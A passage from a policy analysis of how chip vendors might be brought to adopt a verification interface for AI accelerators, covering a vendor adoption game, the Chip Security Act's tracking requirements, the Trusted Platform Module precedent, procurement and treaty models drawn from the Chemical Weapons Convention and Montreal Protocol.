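When *m* is $500 million, each vendor does best by copying the other, which game theorists call an assurance problem. Both vendors may refuse, even though each would earn $450 million more if both adopted. A vendor should adopt if it thinks its rival's probability of adopting is above (e + s)/m, which is 70% in this case. A shared start date or a believable promise could be enough to raise its estimate above that threshold.

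When *m* is $200 million, the vendors are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more by refusing, whatever the other does, so both refuse and give up $150 million. Promises to adopt don't help, because each vendor would profit from breaking its own. A fine for refusing of more than $150 million a year would make adopting the better choice for a vendor whose rival adopts. A fine of more than $350 million would make it the better choice whatever the rival does.

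Coordination is therefore enough when *m* is greater than *e* + *s*, and compulsion is needed when *m* is between *e* and *e* + *s*. If *m* is less than *e*, the vendors lose money even if they adopt together, and a government would have to justify a mandate by its public benefit.

In this game, whether one government's mandate is enough depends on *m*. Suppose the United States compels an American vendor to adopt the interface, and the rival vendor is Chinese. If *m* is $500 million, the game is an assurance problem. The Chinese vendor earns $450 million by adopting and $300 million by refusing, so it adopts too. If *m* is $200 million, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The Chinese vendor refuses, and the mandate only hurts the American vendor, which loses $350 million a year.

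A vendor gains from its rival's adoption only if it can serve the customers who leave the rival. Huawei is short of chips. If it could serve only a tenth of the customers leaving NVIDIA, refusing would earn it $30 million instead of $300 million, and it would do better to adopt, even with the smaller reward. Customers leaving Huawei would mostly be in China, where the US and Chinese governments both limit what NVIDIA can sell. So NVIDIA and Huawei probably face an assurance problem for now, provided that both governments offer a real reward. That could change as Huawei makes more chips.

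NVIDIA and AMD are more likely to face a prisoner's dilemma. AMD would take the greater risk by adopting the interface alone, because its customers are less locked in. But an American mandate would bind both companies.

Nobody seems to have measured *s*. Hindustan Times reports that industry executives expect mandatory tracking to discourage any export deal, and that trade groups expect Chinese companies to benefit. The Townhall column adds that customers who invest in a competing system are hard to win back. These views all come from opponents of the rules. NVIDIA has now made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds abroad, which suggests that it either expects few of them to leave or fears Congress more than it fears losing them.

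### What the Chip Security Act would require

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, sponsors the bill in the House with Bill Foster, a Democrat. In June 2026 Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a version of it as an addition to the annual defence bill. Within a year of the law taking effect, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips that American companies export. The mechanism must reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to China or another country of concern. The text allows four kinds:

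- Periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site.
- Periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary or another organisation that the department considers reliable. The text calls these attestations, but a company makes them, not a chip.
- Location checks in which the chip answers a signal, or ping, from a trusted server.
- Any other mechanism that the department finds convincing.

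The department could require different mechanisms in different regions or from different companies. It would have 210 days to report to Congress on the options and 270 days to propose rules. If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the report would be due in late July 2027 and the final rule at the end of that year.

The text also lists measures that it doesn't direct the department to require, including kill switches, geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside an approved area) and location checks that need new hardware. The requirements don't apply to chips in the United States, chips for PCs and games consoles, or factories that only make other companies' designs. These limits address much of NVIDIA's public statement against kill switches, although the department would keep any powers it has under other laws.

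The bill has become less demanding over time. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the original with the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. In the March version, the main deadline had grown from 180 days to a year, and stronger mechanisms had become optional and might not arrive until about four years after enactment. Rehman claims no legal expertise but quotes the relevant clauses. The June text weakens the bill further. Under the March version, the final rule had to include a duty to report chips that fail their checks, but under the June text it only "may include" one. An August 2025 amendment on the website of the House Rules Committee (2025) called for a mechanism "that permits location verification". Under the June text, an audit could be enough, so a vendor might comply without changing its firmware.

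The June text also addresses the risk of adopting alone. Each year the department would assess how competitive foreign chips are. It could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness, if they conflicted with national security, and if existing export powers hadn't dealt with the foreign chips that the law doesn't cover. All three conditions must hold, so a vendor couldn't rely on a waiver. The department would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. But the waiver gives Huawei a reason to stay out, because selling enough untracked chips abroad might end the requirement for its American competitors.

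The bill promises vendors little in return. The published Senate version says, in a finding with no legal force, that security mechanisms would allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. The June text asks the department to recommend any such changes but doesn't require it to make them. In the game's terms, Congress would impose the cost now and leave *m* for later.

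### Whether tracking is feasible

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association objected that the mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as quoted in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster's account of his private talks with NVIDIA, which he gave to MIT Technology Review on 12 November 2026, contradicts only the claim that the mandates may be infeasible. An engineer can be confident that a location check will work without having tried it on a million chips whose owners want to defeat it.

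According to Infobae, Foster said he hadn't asked NVIDIA why it didn't adopt tracking voluntarily if it was technically possible. The adoption game suggests that NVIDIA didn't want to go first. NVIDIA gave another reason in October 2026, when it told MIT Technology Review that the known diversion was insignificant, "a drop in the ocean" beside China's existing capacity. That is hard to reconcile with the Super Micro case, in which the servers allegedly bought for China were worth about a fifth of Huawei's expected chip revenue for 2026.

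In July 2025, trade associations had asked for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, to evaluate the technology jointly with industry before Congress required anything. They pointed out that some data centres have no internet connection, so their chips couldn't respond to a ping, and that tens of millions of chips and servers are already in use. They also warned that a rushed law could produce incompatible systems. The June text partly addresses the problem of offline data centres by allowing audits.

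The warning about incompatible systems is a good argument for a common standard. A NIST process would take longer than the bill allows, but it would produce a public specification that any vendor could use. Between 1997 and 2001, NIST successfully ran an open competition for a new encryption standard and chose a Belgian design, which was adopted around the world. But in 2014 NIST withdrew a method for generating random numbers, after years of suspicion that the National Security Agency had planted a weakness in it. Because of that case, China would want an equal part in any evaluation.

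Infobae reports that in September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, found pings to be the cheapest of the bill's options. MIT Technology Review also considers them the hardest to evade. The cost finding is plausible because inspectors have to travel, while a server can check thousands of chips remotely. Hypothetically, inspecting 1,000 data centres twice a year at $20,000 a visit would cost $40 million a year, far more than the estimate Ansari reports for location servers. That estimate doesn't include the vendor's firmware work or the sales it might lose, so a vendor might still prefer inspections, which leave its chips unchanged.

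### Where the bill stands

Huizenga's bill has moved slowly since its introduction on 15 May 2025. The Lobby's *Chip Security Act* records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026. Prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges the same month. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* links the bill to a congressional report that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek had used restricted NVIDIA chips.

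Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's version would include it along with two related bills. One would give Congress more control over exports of advanced chips, and the other would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, but the Senate was stalled, according to MeriTalk. The Senate seems to have still been stalled in mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, compared the House's bill with one that only a Senate committee had passed.

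The scandal over Jensen Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive gave the three bills new momentum in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers circulated revised wording and that the House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the final defence bill. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed the measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The Trump administration had commented on the bills without endorsing them (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*).

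In early December 2026 Congress still hadn't agreed on a final text. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, the head of an advocacy group puts the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures pass as high as 65%. His estimate covers the whole set, so the chance for the Chip Security Act alone may be different.

The previous year's defence bill is a reason for caution. In October 2025 the Senate passed a version containing the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for AI chips and which NVIDIA opposed. Mondaq's *"America First" For AI Chips* explains that the House had no matching provision. Negotiators removed the measure from the final law, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). NVIDIA has fewer supporters in Congress now. If the Chip Security Act fails this time,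 its sponsors will have to reintroduce it after 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

### Tracking for one government

The bill would require American vendors to help the US government locate exported chips, so it won't create a neutral interface even if it passes. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanisms and receive any reports. Chips inside the United States would be exempt, so a Chinese inspector would learn nothing about the largest American training runs. The bill mostly wouldn't cover Huawei's chips either, which is why it needs a waiver for foreign competition.

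Rehman argues that the department's records of where exported chips are and who uses them could later help verify a treaty, and objects that the bill makes these records optional. The records would be useful to a treaty body that could see them, but they would cover only one side's exports. China would presumably want similar records of the chips in the United States.

The law could still make a neutral interface cheaper. If the Commerce Department chose pings, American vendors would have to write and maintain firmware that signs timed replies, and a treaty body could reuse it. But the law might also make Beijing less willing to cooperate. The Korea Times reports that Beijing has repeatedly denounced all three bills as attempts to weaponize trade and technology. If a location check began as an American export control, it would be harder to convince China later that it was neutral.

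### How the Trusted Platform Module spread

Governments can also influence a design by buying only products that meet their requirements. The closest precedent is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small root of trust for PCs that can attest to the software that starts the computer. In 1999, Compaq, HP, IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed an alliance to develop the technology, and the alliance's successor published the specification for anyone to use.

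Most home users had never heard of the TPM and wouldn't have paid extra for one. But the US Army began requiring it in new computers in 2006, and in 2007 the Defense Department told its buyers to get it wherever it was available. PC makers sold similar machines to the government and to companies, so the chip became common in business laptops. It became nearly universal only when Microsoft required it. From July 2016, most new Windows 10 computers had to have a TPM 2.0, the current version, and in 2021 Microsoft made one a condition for running Windows 11.

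The process took 22 years, and installing the chip didn't ensure that people used it. When Windows 11 came out, many owners discovered that their computers already had a TPM that was switched off. Procurement can put a part into millions of machines, but verification also requires someone to turn the part on and answer the verifier's requests.

The TPM didn't entrench one supplier. Several companies made the chips, and Intel and AMD later built the same functions into their processors. They could do this because the Defense Department and Microsoft required a published specification instead of a particular company's product.

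AI accelerators have no obvious equivalent of Windows. CUDA comes closest, but NVIDIA controls it and would probably require its own verification system. PyTorch runs on several vendors' chips, but it is open source, so users could remove a verification requirement they disliked.

### China's version

China didn't want a foreign root of trust in its computers. Its encryption rules largely kept TPMs out of PCs sold there, and in 2007 it published a specification for its own device, the Trusted Cryptography Module, which uses Chinese encryption algorithms. PC makers responded by selling different versions in China, with either the Chinese module or no working module.

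The two designs later became more similar. TPM 2.0, released in 2014, lets manufacturers choose among algorithms, including the Chinese ones, and the Chinese company Nationz now makes TPM 2.0 chips. The two countries could therefore share a command format while each used algorithms and manufacturers it trusted. A neutral verification interface might allow the same arrangement.

In 2003 China ordered wireless devices to use WAPI, its own security standard, instead of the one built into Wi-Fi. It suspended the order in 2004 after the United States objected. Several years later, Chinese regulators began approving phones with Wi-Fi as long as they also supported WAPI, and foreign makers, including Apple, added it.

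These cases suggest that the United States and China would begin with separate standards for accelerators. PC and phone makers supported both countries' standards because they sold in both markets. But Huawei sells no accelerators in the United States, and NVIDIA now sells very few in China. Neither has a commercial reason to support the other country's standard, so the standards might never converge unless the governments arrange it. The analogy is also limited because neither country used these devices to verify the other's promises, so a Chinese official could accept a TPM made in China without having to trust one made in America.

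### What governments could require when they buy chips

A government purchasing rule would have less influence over accelerators than the Defense Department had over PCs. If the American government spent a hypothetical $5 billion a year on NVIDIA's chips, that would be about 1.2% of the company's data-centre revenue at the October 2026 rate. NVIDIA could make a special version for the government or decline the business.

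The government would have more influence through the cloud companies from which it rents computing. If Microsoft had to run government work only on chips with the interface, it might find it simpler to buy only chips that have it. But the large cloud companies already keep separate data centres for sensitive government work, so they could install those chips only there.

Traders Union's *Senate NDAA markup adds Warren-backed housing and contractor transparency measures* reports that the Senate committee's defence bill would have the Defense Department use competitive bidding for AI hardware, give priority to technology from several vendors and promote interoperability. A requirement for a common evidence format would fit easily into these provisions. The department could start with a request that costs vendors little, such as published reference measurements for every firmware release.

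Purchasing rules can be broad, but they can also be slow. The National Law Review's *Decoupling from Chinese Chips* describes a ban on federal purchases of products containing chips from certain Chinese companies, including SMIC. Congress passed the ban in December 2022, but officials didn't propose the detailed rule until February 2026. The rule would cover even the smallest purchases and ordinary commercial products. The stated reasons for the ban include malicious firmware and hidden backdoors, much the same fears Beijing has about the H20.

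An American purchasing rule couldn't persuade Huawei to adopt a neutral interface, because Huawei's Ascend accelerators use processors made by SMIC and would be excluded from American procurement either way. Beijing tells state-funded data centres to buy domestic chips, so its purchasing now gives it little influence over NVIDIA. Each government can use procurement to influence its own country's vendors, but a neutral interface would need both governments to ask for the same thing.

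### Whether the largest buyers could require it

The largest cloud companies have far more purchasing power than any government. They accounted for 56% of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue in the October 2026 quarter, or about $240 billion a year at that rate. If their contracts made 1% of each payment depend on NVIDIA supporting the interface, it would have about $2.4 billion a year at stake, 48 times the assumed engineering cost of $50 million.

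Google and Microsoft probably did something similar with Caliptra, but for their own security. A treaty verifier would also want to know how much the cloud companies' chips compute, which the companies would rather keep private. They might insist on published specifications, fingerprints and an open security block, but not activity counters. This would still give a verifier much of what it needs to establish a chip's identity.

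Buyers also face a coordination problem. While chips are scarce, NVIDIA could sell to a less demanding customer, so a cloud company that was alone in insisting on the interface might wait longer for its order. NVIDIA would find it hard to refuse if all the buyers insisted together, but competition authorities might object to rivals jointly dictating terms. Companies usually reduce this risk by writing a standard in an open consortium and then deciding separately whether to require it.

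Chinese buyers may also have more influence than their small share of NVIDIA's revenue suggests. In early 2026 the Commerce Department showed NVIDIA the conditions it planned to attach to chip sales to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* reports that NVIDIA asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu for comments. They suggested edits, and NVIDIA's general counsel then explained their position to American officials. It isn't clear whether the department accepted any, and lawmakers treated the exchange as a scandal. But the episode shows that a vendor can carry proposals between Chinese customers and the American government. Negotiators could use the same route more openly to find out what evidence those customers would accept.

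### Pledges, purchasing rules and mandates compared

A voluntary pledge is the quickest option. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, including NVIDIA and Google, signed a White House accord on advanced AI, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, and AMD, Amazon and Microsoft aren't among the six. Auditing a company's internal controls also wouldn't give another country any evidence about the company's chips. A similar pledge for a verification interface could work if vendors face an assurance problem, where each is willing to adopt the interface provided the others do, and all the important ones sign on the same day. In a prisoner's dilemma, each vendor would have a reason to delay even if the others signed.

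| Method | Coverage | Speed | Risk of entrenching a proprietary system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | Companies that sign, while it suits them | Weeks or months | High, because each vendor can offer its own system |
| Government procurement | Chips that the government buys or rents | Often years to write the rule, then with each purchase | Low if the rule names an open specification |
| Contracts by large buyers | Potentially more than half of NVIDIA's data-centre sales | Perhaps one chip generation | Low for security, but buyers may leave out activity counters |
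| Mandate like the Chip Security Act | Exports by every American vendor | One year for basic tracking, about four for stronger mechanisms | High, because of the short deadline |

The mandate's score in the last column reflects its wording. The June text calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the law takes effect, which favours NVIDIA's existing system. A longer deadline would allow time to write an open specification, but American officials who are worried about smuggling today have little reason to wait.

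Congress could reduce the risk without delaying the law. It could let vendors use their own systems for the first two years and then require a published evidence format that any authorised verifier can read. The Commerce Department might be able to do this even under the June text, since the bill's fourth category accepts any convincing mechanism and the department has to consider improvements after two years. Meanwhile, the Defense Department and the large cloud companies could start buying chips that support the open format, so that it is tested before the law requires it. NVIDIA and AMD would both have to support the format, so neither would lose customers to the other by going first.

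## What treaty obligations could add

Unlike any American law, a treaty could require Huawei to adopt the interface on the same day as NVIDIA and put the keys and the specification under joint control. Large companies supported two earlier treaties that regulated their own products, one on chemical weapons and one on gases that damage the ozone layer. They did so partly because the treaties limited trade with countries that did not join. Similar limits would put much less pressure on the United States and China, which already restrict each other's chips.

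### From a treaty to a company

Treaties bind states, so NVIDIA and Huawei wouldn't sign one. Each government would promise that nobody on its territory would sell or install an advanced accelerator without the interface. It would then pass a law requiring companies to comply, and name an agency to issue licences and punish violations. An international body would check that both governments kept the promise.

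The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, requires every member to pass criminal laws against the activities it bans and to set up a national authority. China had issued its regulations on controlled chemicals in 1995. The US Congress passed its law in October 1998, with civil fines of up to $25,000 for refusing an inspection, and the Commerce Department's detailed rules came more than a year later. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who carry out the convention's inspections, didn't start visiting American commercial plants until 2000, three years after the United States joined. Both governments have imposed the same inspection duties on their own companies before, but with a three-year delay, inspections would miss at least one generation of accelerators.

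A licence requirement would influence an accelerator vendor where a $25,000 fine would not, because a vendor that refused the interface could no longer sell in its home market.

National laws can also weaken a treaty. The 1998 American law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. If Congress or the Chinese government added similar exceptions to an AI agreement, inspectors might never get to examine the most important chips.

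Joint control of keys also requires both governments to take part. Washington could order NVIDIA to accept a second signature on its firmware, but it couldn't order a Chinese agency to supply one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how a treaty might arrange this for flexHEG, the guarantee processor that would sit between an accelerator and the outside world. A few major states or groups of states would all have to sign each firmware update, which would expire after, say, three months. If they disagreed about the next update, a majority could extend the current one, so a single state couldn't make the firmware expire by withholding its signature.

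With only two approvers, however, a majority requires both, so either could let the other's chips expire. The extension rule therefore needs a third approver. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving smaller states a shared vote so that they have a stake in the agreement. That vote could also break a tie between the United States and China.

### Why chemical companies supported inspections

American chemical companies had several reasons to help with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Iraq's use of chemical weapons in the 1980s had drawn attention to the foreign companies that sold Iraq the ingredients, and governments were starting to restrict such exports. The companies also wanted inspection rules they could accept. Their main trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, advised negotiators for about a decade, and companies in several countries hosted practice inspections at working plants.

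The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and limits trade with non-members in each.

| Schedule | Example | Trade with non-members |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Banned |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and dyes, but also to make mustard gas | Banned since April 2000 |
| 3 | Phosgene, used to make plastics | Exports need a government certificate from the buyer's country |

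The United States signed the convention in 1993, but the Senate took more than four years to approve it. If the country had stayed out, these limits would have applied to American exporters. The trade group estimated that they could lose up to $600 million a year, about 1% of the industry's exports, but it was lobbying for ratification and had a reason to choose a high number. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect. Industry support made it hard for opponents to argue that inspections would ruin American business, but the long delay shows that this support wasn't enough on its own.

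### How managed access protects trade secrets

A chemical plant's layout and instruments can reveal how it makes a product. The convention deals with this through managed access, a set of rules for showing inspectors what they need while hiding the rest. The site's staff may remove documents, cover equipment and log off computers. They may ask inspectors to choose rooms at random instead of searching every one, and to test samples only for the presence of listed chemicals. The inspectors' analysers can run in a mode that reports only matches with the list. If the staff hide something relevant, the inspected state must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance another way.

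These rules were written for challenge inspections, which one member can demand at short notice when it suspects another of cheating. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, so managed access has never been tested in a serious dispute. Routine inspections of commercial plants have similar protections, and before the pandemic the OPCW carried out about 240 a year.

Testing only for listed chemicals would translate well to accelerators, because a chip could report whether a training run had passed the agreed limit without revealing the total. Covering equipment to hide it from inspectors would work less well. An inspector can test a sample for sarin without knowing the rest of the plant's recipe, but firmware hidden from inspectors might falsify the chip's count.

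Partly for this reason, Petrie and colleagues propose going well beyond managed access. Each side would show the other its design documents and source code and justify every design choice to the other's experts. Those experts would investigate any choice that looked suspicious and take sample devices apart to check them against the documents.

### DuPont and the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited and later ended the production of CFCs, gases once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. DuPont, an American company, made about a quarter of the world's supply and had opposed regulation since the 1970s. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans, while most European countries didn't, so European producers kept sales that American ones lost. When the Environmental Protection Agency considered new limits in the 1980s, American producers again risked losing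 sales that European producers would keep.

In September 1986 the producers' lobby group, followed by DuPont, came out in favour of an international limit on CFCs. DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. It had cut back its research on them around 1980, because they would cost several times as much as CFCs and few customers would choose to pay more.

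DuPont still didn't want to give up CFCs entirely. In early March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the science didn't justify dramatic cuts. Less than three weeks later, after a scientific panel reported that ozone was already declining over the Northern Hemisphere, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. Common rules and the prospect of substitutes help explain why DuPont accepted a limit, but the new evidence probably made it accept a complete phase-out. CFCs also brought in only about 2% of its revenue.

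The Montreal Protocol's trade measures put pressure on countries rather than companies. Members first had to stop importing CFCs from non-members. Later they also had to stop exporting CFCs to non-members and importing products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them. South Korea had been expanding its own CFC production, but joined in 1992 after recognising that it could lose export markets. The protocol exempted any non-member that could show it was meeting the limits.

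In 1990, members also created a fund to help developing countries switch, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. Both countries joined within two years.

### Where the comparison with AI chips breaks down

Trade measures would work least well on the United States and China, the two countries an AI agreement needs most. The main CFC producers were in countries that traded freely with one another, so those countries had a lot of trade to lose. The United States already blocks Huawei from using TSMC's factories, so that restriction couldn't serve as a new threat, though lifting it could be an incentive. If the United States stayed outside the treaty, other countries could refuse to buy NVIDIA's chips, but they would have nothing as good to replace them with and would probably give up before the United States did.

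Trade limits would put more pressure on countries that only buy chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging used in frontier accelerators, that only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and that only ASML makes EUV machines. If the countries that host these companies joined the United States and China in refusing to supply non-members, a country such as Brazil couldn't legally get advanced accelerators anywhere else. Many countries already depend on foreign computing. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites research that found GPU cloud regions in only 30 countries. Countries that depend on foreign computing might see the treaty as a cartel unless membership guaranteed them a supply.

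NVIDIA also has more at stake than the chemical companies did. Few of them depended on the chemicals the convention restricts, and DuPont had many other products, while NVIDIA gets 93% of its revenue from data centres. DuPont could also sell its customers a more expensive substitute. NVIDIA would sell the same accelerator with an extra part that most customers don't want.

The small number of vendors makes an agreement easier to negotiate but also easier to block. If NVIDIA refused to cooperate, inspectors would miss most of the world's accelerators, whereas if one chemical company refused, they would miss only a few plants. However, each government has only a few companies to pressure.

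Outsiders can sometimes detect CFC production by sampling the air. In the 2010s, scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising and traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese government acted. A secret training run leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere, so verifiers would depend more on the companies that make the equipment.

### What treaty proposals assume about vendors

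Recent proposals mostly assume that governments will secure the vendors' cooperation. In Aarne and Petrie's plan, the states that can produce AI chips agree to add the verification devices. Their model of whether the agreement would last has two players, each a state or bloc, and no companies.

Aarne and Petrie recognise some commercial obstacles. A vendor's security features may be so tightly integrated with its other proprietary systems that a government couldn't easily make other vendors copy them. Vendors also hurry to release new chips and do less security testing as a result. Aarne and Petrie would therefore rather start from an open design such as Caliptra or OpenTitan, with more money from governments and philanthropists.

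If the two blocs couldn't agree on one design, each accelerator could contain two security processors, one from each bloc, and lock down if their outputs didn't match. In Aarne and Petrie's example, overhead rises from 5% to 10% of the accelerator's cost. On a $30,000 accelerator, that would be an increase from $1,500 to $3,000. The more serious problem for a vendor is that a fault in either processor could stop the chip.

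They would also have inspectors watch production and test about one finished device in 1,000. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into the supply, inspectors would have a 63% chance of catching at least one, rising to 95% for 3,000 devices. At the 2.2 million GPUs a quarter estimated earlier for NVIDIA, they would test about 2,200 each quarter, worth $66 million at $30,000 each. Most would survive the tests, so the cost would be much lower. A vendor would probably worry more about shipment delays.

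Petrie and colleagues expect customers' demand for security, together with American export rules, to produce the first version of the technology. Governments would then require it for some uses and later adapt it for an international agreement. Their example of an export rule that could start this process was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the American government abandoned a month after they published the paper. They also say companies "should be encouraged" to open-source their existing modules, and name NVIDIA's GPU System Processor, which runs much of the firmware that manages the GPU.

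Baker and colleagues list the adoption of vetted designs into leading AI chips as an unsolved problem, but they give it only one line. They treat the vendor partly as a threat, since a verifier may not trust the chip's supplier. Three of their six layers of verification rely on people instead of devices: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. A treaty body with these sources would depend less on any one vendor.

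*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes substantial political will and governments that play a major role in AI development. Under those conditions, vendors would have little freedom to refuse. The paper also points out that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras without NVIDIA's help.

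If a treaty is coming anyway, a vendor should compare the interface with the alternative, which may be foreign inspectors visiting its customers' data centres. Those customers might prefer a chip that lets inspectors check a few facts remotely, in which case the interface would reduce distrust rather than cause it.

Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison leaves out commercial friction, but it shows why vendors may object to a treaty even if they can accept the interface. Four of the eight proposals it compares include kill switches, which NVIDIA has publicly rejected, and two would cap chip production. If a treaty reduced demand for accelerators by 1%, NVIDIA would lose about $3.15 billion a year in gross profit, as much as it would gain from China in the earlier example where the interface reassured both governments. *G* excludes this loss because it comes from the treaty's limits, but NVIDIA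 would count it when deciding how to lobby.

### Whether vendors prefer one international standard

Supporters of a treaty can argue that a company would rather meet one international standard than a different one in every country. If the first standard cost $50 million a year to support and each additional one cost $20 million, supporting four countries' standards would cost $110 million, and a common standard would save $60 million. NVIDIA would barely notice that amount, so the savings alone would be a weak reason for it to want a common standard. A small vendor would notice the savings, but only if it sold in all four countries. Huawei sells mostly in China, so it would save almost nothing.

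The history of CFCs suggests a better reason for chip makers to support a treaty. American producers had already lived with a national rule that didn't bind their European competitors, and they preferred an international limit to another national rule. NVIDIA and AMD could make the same argument if Congress passed the Chip Security Act, since it would bind them and not Huawei. In the earlier adoption game, a vendor that adopts alone loses $350 million, but a treaty that made both vendors adopt together would turn that loss into a gain.

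However, a vendor may prefer several weak national rules to one strict international one. NVIDIA, for example, designed the weaker H20 for China and kept selling its stronger chips elsewhere. A treaty might apply the same rule in every market. A company with a protected home market, such as Huawei, may also like a national standard that keeps foreign rivals out. Vendors are therefore likely to oppose an international standard while they expect to avoid regulation, and to support one once they expect a costly national standard that would not apply to their competitors.

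### Treaty terms that would change the balance

Negotiators could write terms aimed at each part of *G*, a vendor's net gain.

| Treaty term | Effect on *G* | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every vendor adopts on the same date | Lowers *T*, because customers can't switch to a chip without the interface | One government may pass its law late |
| Members don't trade in accelerators with non-members | Raises *M* for vendors in member states | Little effect on vendors that sell mostly at home |
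| Members share the cost of the design and reviews | Lowers *E*, mainly for small vendors | Large vendors barely need the money |
| Inspectors see only what they need, and the interface covers only evidence | Lowers *E* and *T* by protecting secrets, and *R* by leaving software and chip links alone | The hidden parts may be the ones that matter |
| A vendor that follows the specification gets a safe harbour | Raises *P* | Member states bear more of the risk |
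| Members guarantee market access to compliant chips | Raises *M* | Governments can invoke national security |

A common start date would need a way to handle delays. The treaty could postpone each country's duties until both governments had passed their laws and certified the first chips from their main vendors. Neither NVIDIA nor Huawei would then have to go first, though either government could hold up the agreement by delaying its certificates.

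Negotiators could copy the Montreal Protocol's exemption for non-members that meet that treaty's limits. A vendor from a country outside the chip treaty could sell to members if it accepted the interface and inspections. This would help a start-up in a country that was slow to join and make it harder to accuse the members of running a cartel.

Guaranteed market access would be the most valuable term for NVIDIA and probably the hardest to obtain. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes a similar promise, barring members from keeping restrictions on peaceful chemical trade with each other that are incompatible with the convention. But the Australia Group, made up of mostly Western countries, continued to coordinate controls on chemical exports, including exports to other convention members. The group argued that its controls were consistent with the convention, while Iran and several other members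 objected. An AI agreement would have to specify which chips each country must let in, how many, and who decides disputes.

States can withdraw from even a clear treaty promise. A member can leave the Chemical Weapons Convention with 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The Montreal Protocol requires a year's notice, which a member can give only after four years. A longer notice period would help a vendor that had to design new hardware. In the earlier example, a deal with a 30% yearly chance of collapse had a 34% chance of surviving a three-year design period. If a treaty cut the yearly chance of collapse to 10%, an assumed figure, the chance of survival would be 73%.

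### What the United States and China are discussing

The U.S. and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but the commitments they have announced don't cover hardware. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. In the announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the topic "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it AI, but neither passage mentions chips or inspections. The next exchange was due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

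On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share practices for testing advanced models before release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

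Chips remain a source of conflict. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) notes that neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's summary of his meeting with Xi mentioned AI chips, though the American government had tightened its restrictions days earlier. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* adds that the Chinese summary promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough. They were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

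A verification interface would do little to help check the military promise. Aarne and Petrie point out that a chip could not easily detect whether it was controlling a drone, let alone for what purpose. Model testing is a more promising place to start. They suggest that if only a few trustworthy devices were available, states could reserve them for tests whose results both sides could believe. At $30,000 each, 1,000 accelerators would cost $30 million, which the two governments could easily split. The vendor would have to open up only one product, and its customer would have asked for the interface.
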